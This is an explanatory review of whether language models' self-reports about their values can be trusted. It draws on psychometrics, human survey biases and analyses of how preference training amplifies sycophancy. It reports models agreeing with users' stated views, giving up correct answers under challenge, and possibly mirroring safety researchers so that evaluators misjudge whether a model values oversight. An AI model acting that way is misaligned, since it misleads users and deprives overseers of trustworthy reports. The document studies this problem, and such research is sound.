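# Validity of language models' self-reported values under sycophancy and value mirroring

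## Asking a language model what it values

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked about their values, they usually answer fluently and confidently. Researchers, auditors and developers collect these answers with questionnaires, rankings and interviews, and treat them as evidence about the model. A model's statement about its values or likely behaviour is called a self-report. Assistants tend to adapt to the person they are talking to, so a self-report may reflect the model, the person asking, the wording of the question, or some mixture of these.

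Suppose two people ask the same model whether a country should care more about individual freedom or about keeping its traditions. One has just mentioned campaigning to legalise drugs, and the other has mentioned teaching at a religious school. The model's answer to the campaigner puts freedom first, and its answer to the teacher puts tradition first. The model may have no priority here and base its answer on whatever the conversation supplies. It may have a priority that only one of the answers reflects. The answers may also differ from run to run for reasons unrelated to either person. Two answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a single answer would be more misleading. If only the campaigner had asked, the model would appear to value freedom, and there would be no reason to check further.

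The campaigner's remark is an asker cue, meaning any information in a prompt about who is asking or what that person believes. Many studies instead use a default prompt, which is the question with no stated asker. Even then, a questionnaire item can suggest what sort of person is asking.

### What "value" means for a model

The term "values" comes from psychology. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He also describes them as beliefs tied to emotion. There is no agreed way to check for emotion in a language model, and researchers who study models mostly leave that part of the definition out.

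*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. It identifies values from the replies alone. If a user complains that a job does not fit and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply counts as expressing personal agency, even if it never uses those words. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, likewise studies systematic patterns in responses and makes no claim about experience or sentience.

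A value in this sense is a consideration that regularly guides a model's answers and choices. A stable value is a priority that the model expresses consistently when the asker, wording, format and session change. This definition keeps Schwartz's requirement that values hold across situations but leaves out emotion. By these definitions, a model that sided with every asker would value agreement, because agreement would regularly guide its answers, but it would have no stable value on freedom or tradition.

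### The main instruments

Schwartz's theory sorts human values into ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. His Portrait Values Questionnaire measures them through short descriptions of people, 40 in one common version. One conformity item describes someone who thinks it important never to annoy others, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that the questionnaire uses portraits because people who have no abstract conception of their values can still recognise them when they compare themselves with someone else. It is unclear what the corresponding comparison would be for a model.

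Researchers use the questionnaire on models anyway, with little adaptation. In the prompts of *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the model rates each portrait from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). One prompt tells it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. Another asks about the values typically associated with its responses and behaviour. Only the question about behaviour fits the definition of a value given above. Researchers then average the ratings for each value and compare the averages. Four of the six options are on the "like me" side. Schwartz made his scales lopsided on purpose because human respondents use that side more, but this also gives a model that tends to agree more ways to do so.

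The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire from 2001 with 62 propositions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 14 about the economy and 18 about personal social values. One example, given in *PRISM* (2024), links the freedom of markets to the freedom of people. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each proposition, but there is no neutral option. The test converts their answers into two coordinates from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from social libertarian to authoritarian.

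Researchers can ask a model to compare values in pairs instead of rating them on a scale. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 values that an earlier team drew from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For each of the 120 possible pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, the model is asked which value it puts first. A value's score is the share of its decided comparisons in which the model chose it. The resulting order gives the model's stated preferences, which are what it says it prioritises in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, the priorities implied by the model's choices in concrete cases, the study presents 3,000 dilemmas and rates the values behind the chosen and rejected actions with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players.

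Forcing a model to choose between two values hides any indifference between them. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the models picked neither value in 48.2% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. A ranking from first to sixteenth can therefore rest largely on preferences that the model would not have expressed unless forced to choose.

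Open interviews have no fixed options. An interviewer might ask whether a model accepts the way its developer trained it, then press it on its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes automated interviews of this sort about the model's circumstances. An interview can raise considerations that no questionnaire lists, but a person or another model has to interpret the transcript before the answers can be counted.

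### How an answer arises and how researchers read it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Researchers can read a model's answer to a multiple-choice item in two ways. They can have the model write a response and extract the letter or number from it, usually over several runs, or they can look at the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next token. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses these probabilities to answer the Political Compass Test. It presents every proposition twice, once with the agreeing options first and once with the disagreeing options first, averages the two sets of probabilities, keeps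 the most likely option, and submits the 62 answers to the test's own website.

In a hypothetical question with two options, a model might give "agree" a probability of 0.70 when it is listed first and 0.40 when it is listed last. The average is 0.55, so the model is recorded as agreeing. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.99 in both orders is recorded the same way. Averaging offsets a preference for one position in the list, but keeping only the most likely option discards how strongly the model favored it.

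Free-text answers avoid the option letters used in multiple choice, but a person or a second model must decide what position each answer expresses. The format can matter more than the judge. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a Mistral model always agreed with one proposition in multiple-choice form and always disagreed with it in free text.

To build an assistant, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model only continues text, so it might follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as on an exam paper. All the training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. An important part of this is preference training, in which human or AI judges compare answers to the same prompt and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic, for example, pays crowd workers to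 select preferred answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) point out in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that judges tend to prefer agreement. This makes it plausible that preference training rewards a model for echoing its user.

An ordinary conversation does not change a trained model, only the text it works from. A session is one conversation, and the model has access to its earlier text until it ends. Within a session, a remark about drug legalisation can still shape an answer about freedom ten messages later. A new session starts without the remark, unless the product stores notes about its users and inserts them into later conversations. An asker cue can then be present even if the user has typed nothing about themselves in the current session.

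### Sycophancy and value mirroring

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and consistency. Warmth and genuine agreement do not qualify on their own.

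Value mirroring means expressing a value because the user has expressed it or seems to hold it. Mirroring and sycophancy can each occur without the other. If a woman writing a eulogy says that her father prized honesty, and the assistant suggests mentioning his faults for honesty's sake, the assistant mirrors her value without misleading anyone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that agrees is being sycophantic, but no value is involved.

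Sycophancy and value mirroring overlap when a model abandons its own judgement to side with the user on a moral question. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that remember their users, calls this subtype value-level sycophancy and distinguishes it from accepting a user's false claims. It is harder to identify because a moral dilemma has no equivalent of a factual question's correct answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that whether a model reflects a user's perspective too much depends on a normative judgement.

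Mirroring is also difficult to count. Huang and colleagues record it whenever the user and Claude express the same value in a conversation. This criterion is looser than the definition above, because Claude might have expressed the value anyway, and their method does not record who expressed it first. They leave open whether the mirroring they found is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

The distinction makes little difference for measurement. Adopting a user's values may be what good help with a eulogy requires, but it makes the answer unreliable when the model is asked what it values itself. In the example of the campaigner and the teacher, the model presents each answer as its own priority, so the change also makes its answers inconsistent. The change would probably count as sycophantic under Li and colleagues' test if the cues caused it.

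### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. One common index, Cronbach's alpha, rises towards 1 as items meant to measure the same thing correlate more strongly. For the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.64 across the ten values in human samples, ranging from 0.47 to 0.75. This average is modest even though the questionnaire was designed for people.

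Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test can be highly reliable without having any construct validity. For example, a model that always picks option A would produce the same profile every time it took a political questionnaire with the options in the same order, but the profile would reflect only the order of the options. Ye and colleagues cite work in which some real models favoured the option labelled "A" on political surveys, and in which the answers looked random once the researchers had corrected for this.

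Mirroring can produce the same combination. If a model fits its answers to the asker, and the same asker repeats the same wording, its answers will agree closely. Repetition alone cannot expose this, because the asker or the wording has to change. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own circumstances were highly consistent across repeated interviews. That consistency does not resolve the concern the model expressed most often in those assessments, which was about the validity of its self-reports. The model said they might be positive only because of its training.

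Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour measured separately. An answer that mirrors the asker's values might predict quite well how the model will behave with that person, but poorly how it will behave with anyone else.

### Who relies on the answers

Political-bias audits are the most familiar use of models' self-reported values. An auditor asks a model a fixed set of questions and scores its answers to place it on an ideological scale. Törnberg and Schimmel describe these audits as assuming that the score captures a stable property of the model. They found that a single sentence about the asker's politics changed the results. If the model is mirroring the asker, the audit attributes to the model a position that is partly the auditor's, and the score is a poor guide to the answers that users with other politics will get. A developer who retrained the model to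 correct its score could be correcting for the wrong thing.

Safety evaluators have a different interest in a model's values. As models increasingly act as agents, using tools with limited supervision, the risks depend on what they tend to do as well as what they can do. Mahajan and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring values. When a safety researcher asks a model whether it values human oversight, the pleasing answer is obvious. If the model mirrors the researcher's concern, the researcher may approve a system whose priorities shift under instructions from an operator who finds oversight a nuisance. Questions from someone who plainly expects a power-hungry machine could also produce the opposite error, drawing out alarming statements that don't correspond to anything the model would do.

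Welfare assessments ask whether a model might have interests that deserve moral consideration. They depend on self-reports more heavily than audits do, because less other evidence is available. Anthropic's assessment also looks at the affect that models express in training and deployment, and at their choices between tasks. But a model may say it is content or distressed because the interviewer expects it to. A developer who relies on such answers could overlook a real problem, or spend effort on a complaint that came from the interviewer.

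## What research on human respondents found about self-report

Psychologists and survey researchers have found several different sources of error in people's self-reports. Respondents wanted approval, guessed at the purpose of a study, noticed who was asking, and often did not know why they had done something. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another.

### The wish to look good

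Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It is hard to measure because a flattering answer may also be true. In the 1950s the psychologist Allen Edwards built a scale for it from items in the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. A student who denied having disturbed sleep scored a point for desirable responding. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that few students have such symptoms, so a high score could reflect either good health or a wish to impress.

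Crowne and Marlowe wanted items for which the flattering answer would probably be untrue. They collected statements about conduct that people approve of but rarely live up to, such as never having intensely disliked anyone, and about common faults, such as sometimes enjoying gossip. Ten judges rated 50 candidate items, and a trial with 76 students reduced those that remained to 33. "True" is the flattering answer to 18 of these and "false" to the other 15, so a respondent who says "true" to everything gets a middling score.

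The new scale was reliable. Its internal consistency was 0.88 among 39 students, and when 31 of them took it again a month later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89. It was also much less strongly correlated with symptoms than Edwards's scale was. Its correlation with a measure of anxiety was −0.25, compared with −0.75 for Edwards's.

People who score high on a social desirability scale may be misleading the researcher, or they may sincerely think too well of themselves. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, tested this distinction in two studies with 511 undergraduates. The common desirability scales fell into two clusters, which Paulhus interpreted as impression management (deliberate self-presentation to an audience) and self-deception (an overly positive self-view that the respondent honestly holds). A further study compared anonymous answers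 with public ones and found that scores rose most in public on the impression-management scales, as expected if those answers are partly meant to impress. Paulhus recommended correcting personality self-reports for impression management but not for self-deception.

### Guessing what the study is for

People who volunteer for experiments also want the experiment to succeed. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to its subjects "demand characteristics". They include campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change.

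In an informal pilot with three or four people per group, Orne's laboratory gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours with the subject still working. Subjects who had to tear up each finished sheet also continued for hours, and afterwards explained that they had thought the task was an endurance test.

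A more formal experiment isolated the cues. Other researchers had reported that sensory deprivation disturbs people's performance, and Orne suspected that the alarming preparations were partly responsible. Subjects spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, without any sensory deprivation. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The experimenters told ten others that they were control subjects and gave them no button. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

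Orne also suspected that obvious cues can backfire, because subjects who realise what the experimenter hopes for may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. If so, finding no effect from a blatant hint does not rule out an effect from a subtle one.

### Who is asking

Interviewers can influence answers even when they read every question exactly as written. Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988), in *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes*, examined the answers of Black respondents in the National Election Studies, a long-running series of American surveys. Respondents were much more likely to express warmth and closeness towards white people when the interviewer was white. The interviewer's race did not affect the warmth they expressed towards Black people, but it did affect how close they said they felt to them, which the researchers attributed to the question's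 format.

The same surveys seemed to show that Black respondents came to feel less close to other Black people between 1976 and 1984. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the trend was an artefact of changes in the racial make-up of the interviewing staff. An analyst who looked only at the answers would have reported a real change in how close respondents felt.

Respondents presumably react to who they think is asking, and they are often wrong about it. When Pew Research Center (2017) asked people to guess their interviewer's race or ethnicity, 63% of Black respondents and 45% of other respondents correctly identified Black interviewers. Only 23% of non-Hispanic respondents recognised a Hispanic interviewer as Hispanic. A comparison based on the interviewers' actual race therefore mixes people who identified it correctly with people who didn't notice it or got it wrong.

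### Coming to believe what one said

Speakers adjust what they say to suit their listeners, and their memories can shift to match what they said. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes demonstrated this in 1978. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes their design. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted favourably or unfavourably. In an example from Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), Michael rarely changes his mind even when he might do better to, which could be seen as persistent or stubborn. Participants then described the man to someone who had to identify him, after learning that this person liked or disliked him.

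Participants' descriptions were biased towards the listener's opinion, and so were their later memories of the essay, even when they were first asked to recall it two weeks afterwards. The memory bias disappeared among participants who expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it.

Echterhoff and colleagues found that the bias in memory also disappeared when participants learned that the listener had failed to identify the man, and that it did not arise when the listener belonged to an out-group. Trust in the listener's judgement accounted for much of this pattern, so people seem to adopt the tuned version when they regard the listener as a reliable judge of the truth. If an interviewer checks an answer by asking again later, a consistent reply may therefore only repeat what the first interview produced.

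### Not knowing one's own reasons

Respondents with no wish to please anyone can still be wrong about the reasons for their choices. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

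Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared people's accounts of their own judgements with the guesses of outsiders. Subjects read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers varied details such as her looks, then rated her and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. These reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Outsiders who knew only a summary of the details gave much the same answers and were about as accurate.

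Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used shared theories about what usually influences such judgements. They proposed a stricter test of self-awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. By this test, even the participants' 0.94 is not evidence of introspection, because observers reached 0.98.

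Researchers still dispute how far the conclusion extends. Critics who reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data found evidence that subjects had some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people have a great deal of private knowledge about themselves, and restricted their doubts to knowledge of mental processes. "I care about tradition" could express private knowledge of this sort, but their evidence bears much more directly on causal claims such as "I chose this because I care about tradition".

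### Remedies in the wording and the interviewing

Reverse-keyed items counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose respondents rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 6, one saying that people should keep their family's customs and the other that customs should not hold anyone back. The researcher subtracts the second rating from 7, then averages the two scores. A traditionalist who answers 5 and 2 scores 5 and 5 after reversal, an average of 5. Someone who agrees with everything and answers 5 and 5 scores 5 and 2, an average of 3.5, which is the midpoint of the scale. Reversal does little against flattery, because a respondent who wants to look traditional can see which answer to give to each item.

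To measure interviewer effects, a survey organisation assigns interviewers to respondents at random, records who interviewed whom, and compares the answers. Even with random assignment, answers can differ because some interviewers persuade different people to take part. Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, pooled 36 surveys from the 2008 US presidential campaign. Of the registered voters who spoke to a Black interviewer, 43.9% said they would vote for Barack Obama, compared with 42.0% of those who spoke to a white interviewer. About 78% of that gap arose because Black and white interviewers had recruited different respondents. Kim and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have mistaken the same recruitment effect for respondents changing their answers.

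The list experiment protects respondents who would be embarrassed to answer openly. Researchers split a sample at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. The second does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one. Suppose the averages are 1.6 and 1.9. Because the groups were split at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.6 in both, so the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive one. Each person who agrees with it adds one to the count, so about 30% agree. If only 12% agree when asked outright, about 18% of people appear to be hiding their view.

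The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the 30% could easily be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. The method also assumes that adding the fourth statement does not change how people respond to the other three. It cannot show whether a particular person agrees with the fourth statement, unless that person agrees with all four.

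Edward Jones and Harold Sigall's bogus pipeline (1971) persuades respondents that concealment is useless. The experimenter attaches them to an impressive machine that supposedly reads attitudes from tiny muscle signals. To convince respondents that it works, the experimenter has it display opinions they gave earlier on a questionnaire, which the researchers have secretly seen. The experimenter then hides the dial and asks the respondent to predict what it will show on the sensitive question. Someone who believes in the machine would rather admit an unattractive opinion than be exposed as a liar. The procedure, which requires the researcher to lie, works against impression management but has no obvious effect on self-deception, because people who have deceived themselves will sincerely predict a flattering reading.

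### What a score is a score of

All these remedies assume that the questions measure the intended property. Researchers can check a typing test by watching people type, but no single observation can establish how much someone values tradition. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed such cases in a 1955 paper on construct validity. They proposed that researchers spell out a network of claims linking the property to other properties and to things anyone can observe. For example, people who value tradition might be expected to keep more religious holidays, and to score higher on the questionnaire than members of a group devoted to abolishing old customs.

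If the predictions come true, both the test and the theory gain support. If one fails, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly run, and researchers cannot tell which from the failure alone. Validation therefore means gradually accumulating evidence for one interpretation of the scores, which no single coefficient can establish.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this programme into a procedure in 1959. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix requires at least two properties, each measured by at least two methods. In the invented example below, people rate their own commitment to tradition and to achievement, and a friend of each person rates that person on both.

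| | Tradition, own rating | Achievement, own rating | Tradition, friend's rating | Achievement, friend's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition, own rating | 0.80 | | | |
| Achievement, own rating | 0.50 | 0.78 | | |
| Tradition, friend's rating | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.82 | |
| Achievement, friend's rating | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities, and all look good. People's own ratings of tradition correlate at 0.45 with their friends' ratings, so they agree fairly well about who is traditional. The correlations between one value in people's own ratings and the other value in their friends' ratings are much lower, at 0.15 and 0.12, so the agreement is about tradition in particular. People and their friends agree much less about achievement, where the correlation of 0.20 is barely higher than those two.

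The most worrying result is that people's own ratings of two different values, tradition and achievement, correlate at 0.50, higher than the 0.45 between two measures of the same value. Perhaps some people rate themselves highly on everything. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would see good reliabilities and could easily mistake the link between the two values for a fact about human values. The friends' ratings reveal the problem because they do not share the questionnaire's particular errors, whereas a second questionnaire in the same format probably would.

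### Bias or character

Outside evidence also bears on an old dispute about social desirability scales. Many researchers treated a high score as contamination and subtracted its influence from other results. But some people are unusually considerate, and they can score high on questions about considerate behaviour and be mistaken for fakers. Crowne and Marlowe's objection to Edwards therefore applies to their scale too, though less strongly. They had defined what they were measuring as a need for approval, and two decades later Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that the scale appears to measure dependence on approval and defensiveness, both of which are traits.

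In 1983, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's self-reports with ratings from their spouses. If social desirability scores capture distortion, correcting for them should bring the self-reports and ratings closer together. The correction did not improve agreement, and in most cases reduced it. This is good evidence that the scales measure a fair amount of real character, but the participants were research volunteers, who had little to gain by flattering themselves. Job applicants have more reason to distort their answers, and Dodaj, in *Social Desirability and Self-Reports*, describes such distortion as a key concern for selection specialists. The same score may reflect mostly character in one setting and mostly self-promotion in another, so it is hard to defend using a standard correction across settings.

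### When the respondent is a model

Some of these problems are much easier to handle with a language model. A researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times in fresh sessions, with no memory of earlier attempts. The same model can face every kind of asker and take both versions of a list experiment, which would make a human respondent suspicious. The asker also can't change who takes part, as the telephone interviewers did, although a model may still decline to answer.

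Other problems are harder to solve for language models than for people. The correlations in Campbell and Fiske's matrix come from differences between people, so a thousand runs of one model can't replace a thousand respondents. Paulhus could compare public answers with anonymous ones, but it is unclear what would count as an anonymous setting for a model, since even a default prompt is a request from someone.

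The larger difficulty is that the list experiment and the bogus pipeline were designed for respondents who hold one opinion and voice another. People don't always fit this description. Kim and colleagues note that a person with no ready answer may put one together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A model, too, may not have a private opinion behind its public one. If it endorses a statement more often in a list than when asked directly, it may have been concealing an opinion when asked directly, or it may simply respond differently to lists.

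## Why assistants repeat users' values, and how often

Developers train an assistant to give answers that judges prefer. If the judges prefer agreement even slightly, training can turn that preference into a strong tendency to agree with users. The assistant can therefore tell users what they want to hear without wanting approval or trusting their judgement, which are the usual motives when people do this with interviewers.

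In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published test questions in which the user states a view on philosophy, politics or language-processing research, and found that larger models tended to side with the user more often. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and showed that models often give up correct answers when the user asks whether they are sure. They also reported that human judges can favour an answer that agrees with the user even when it is no more truthful.

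Both sets of tests still detect sycophancy in a much newer model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave them to GPT-5.4-mini without telling it how to behave. On Perez's two-option questions, the model matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored the user. One of Sharma's tests asks for feedback on the same piece of work with and without a remark from the user. When the user claimed to really like the work, the feedback was more positive than without the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. When the user claimed to really dislike it, the figure was 2.2%.

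### How training amplifies a slight preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. In RLHF, judges first see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.

The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number r, its reward. The rewards should predict the judges' choices through this formula:

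P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a larger gap between the rewards makes the answer with the higher reward more likely to win. Fitting means adjusting the rewards until the predictions match the judges' choices as closely as possible.

Finally, the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is a weight, λ, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved. The ideal compromise between reward and penalty has a simple form:

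new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r / λ)

Suppose a user says that tradition matters more than freedom and asks what the model thinks. The starting model agrees half the time. Judges who compare an agreeing answer with a disagreeing one prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time, so the gap in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/0.1), which is about 7.4. Even odds become 7.4 to 1, so the trained model agrees about 88% of the time.

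The size of the penalty matters as much as the judges' preference. With λ = 1, the same model would agree 55% of the time, the same rate at which the judges prefer agreement. With λ = 0.05, it would agree 98% of the time. A developer who weakens the penalty for an unrelated reason, such as to get clearer writing, will also make the model agree more often.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed only 2% of the time, the same training would raise this to about 13%, a much smaller change in percentage points. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when the starting model is confident regardless of the user's stance. A model is likely to be confident about simple arithmetic but may have no settled answer about freedom and tradition. Training could therefore amplify agreement more on value questions, although the paper focuses on users' false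 beliefs and does not test this.

The example also gives every agreeing answer the same reward. Real rewards vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that this can reverse the effect. Suppose that every disagreeing answer has a reward of 0.1. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, and the tenth, perhaps an unusually charming one, has a reward of 0.5. Agreeing answers then have an average reward of 0.05, lower than that of disagreeing answers. With λ = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 85%, because the few charming answers make up most of what the model produces. A model can therefore learn to agree more often even when judges usually prefer honest disagreement.

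These calculations describe an optimum that real training only approximates. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. In the worked example, taking 0.20 off the reward of every agreeing answer would keep the model at 50%. It is clear which answers to penalise when the user holds a false belief, but on a question about tradition, someone must first decide when agreement is wrong.

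### Whether judges prefer agreement

The formula explains what happens if judges prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this preference in three public collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena holds votes from people using an open website, and Community Alignment holds choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). In an earlier check, the grading method matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

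| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Share preferring the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

The last column follows from the other three. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, which is accurate for a single comparison, but the 55% in the worked example lies within this range. With the same penalty and starting point as in that example, 58.8% would produce a model that agrees about 97% of the time, and 52.5% would produce one that agrees about 73% of the time. This is only an illustration because it assumes that agreement alone explains the judges' choices, and agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

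The preference for validating answers varies with the type of claim and the collection, which is a better reason to doubt the simple story. Judges in all three collections favoured validating answers when the user had made a valid factual claim, as they should. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results differed. The more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but was slightly lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment. How judges are recruited and instructed seems to matter a good deal. Someone voting on an answer to their own question may want support more than an annotator in a study of diverse values does.

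A reward model might learn to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, or it might simply learn to reward agreement in general, especially if many users in its training data happen to be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the second possibility but did not train a model on the human judgements, so they cannot say which happens.

### Rubrics, warmth and approval

A developer can replace human judges with an AI model that scores answers against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could accidentally reward agreement. From 3,602 values derived from *Values in the Wild*, they picked 20 whose rubrics seemed likely to do so, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious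 corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric, on 20 opposite rubrics that played down the same values, and on a neutral one. They counted how often each version agreed when it should have objected. Of the 20 versions trained to emphasise a value, 19 agreed inappropriately more often than the neutral version. On average, the value-emphasising versions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, the neutral version 37.9% and the opposite versions 36.9%. The gap between the value-emphasising and opposite versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

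Among 20 values picked at random, emphasising intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations made the model less sycophantic, while emphasising self-expression or context-awareness made it more so. The rubric for context-awareness rewarded answers that "align with the user's evident worldview", which is close to an instruction to mirror values. The experiment shows that a rubric's wording can push a model towards agreement, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. The effect was also small compared with the 37.9% that the neutral rubric already produced.

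Training language models to be warm seems to carry a similar risk. In 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* that it can reduce the models' accuracy and increase sycophancy. OpenAI has also described a case of sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI attributed it to too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. This explanation fits the mechanism well, but it is a developer's diagnosis of one incident, without the matched comparisons of a controlled experiment.

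A developer who measures success by user ratings may find sycophancy hard to remove. Naveed and Fain asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary model. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. The two sycophantic versions rated no better than the ordinary model, which was already fairly agreeable.

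### Counting mirrored values in real conversations

These experiments show that training can favour mirroring, but they don't measure how often users encounter it. The main evidence on frequency comes from *Values in the Wild*, in which Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025, about 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a smaller Claude model to remove conversations that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210 that required subjective judgement.

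Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the assistant's and the user's values, using labels of one to four words. It could infer the assistant's values from what the assistant chose to say or do, but for privacy reasons it counted a user's values only if the user had stated them. It found at least one assistant value in 98.6% of conversations and at least one user value in 45.1%. In total, it listed 3,307 different assistant values and 2,483 different user values. Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and accepted the assistant's labels in 98.8% of cases and the users' in 93.8%. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

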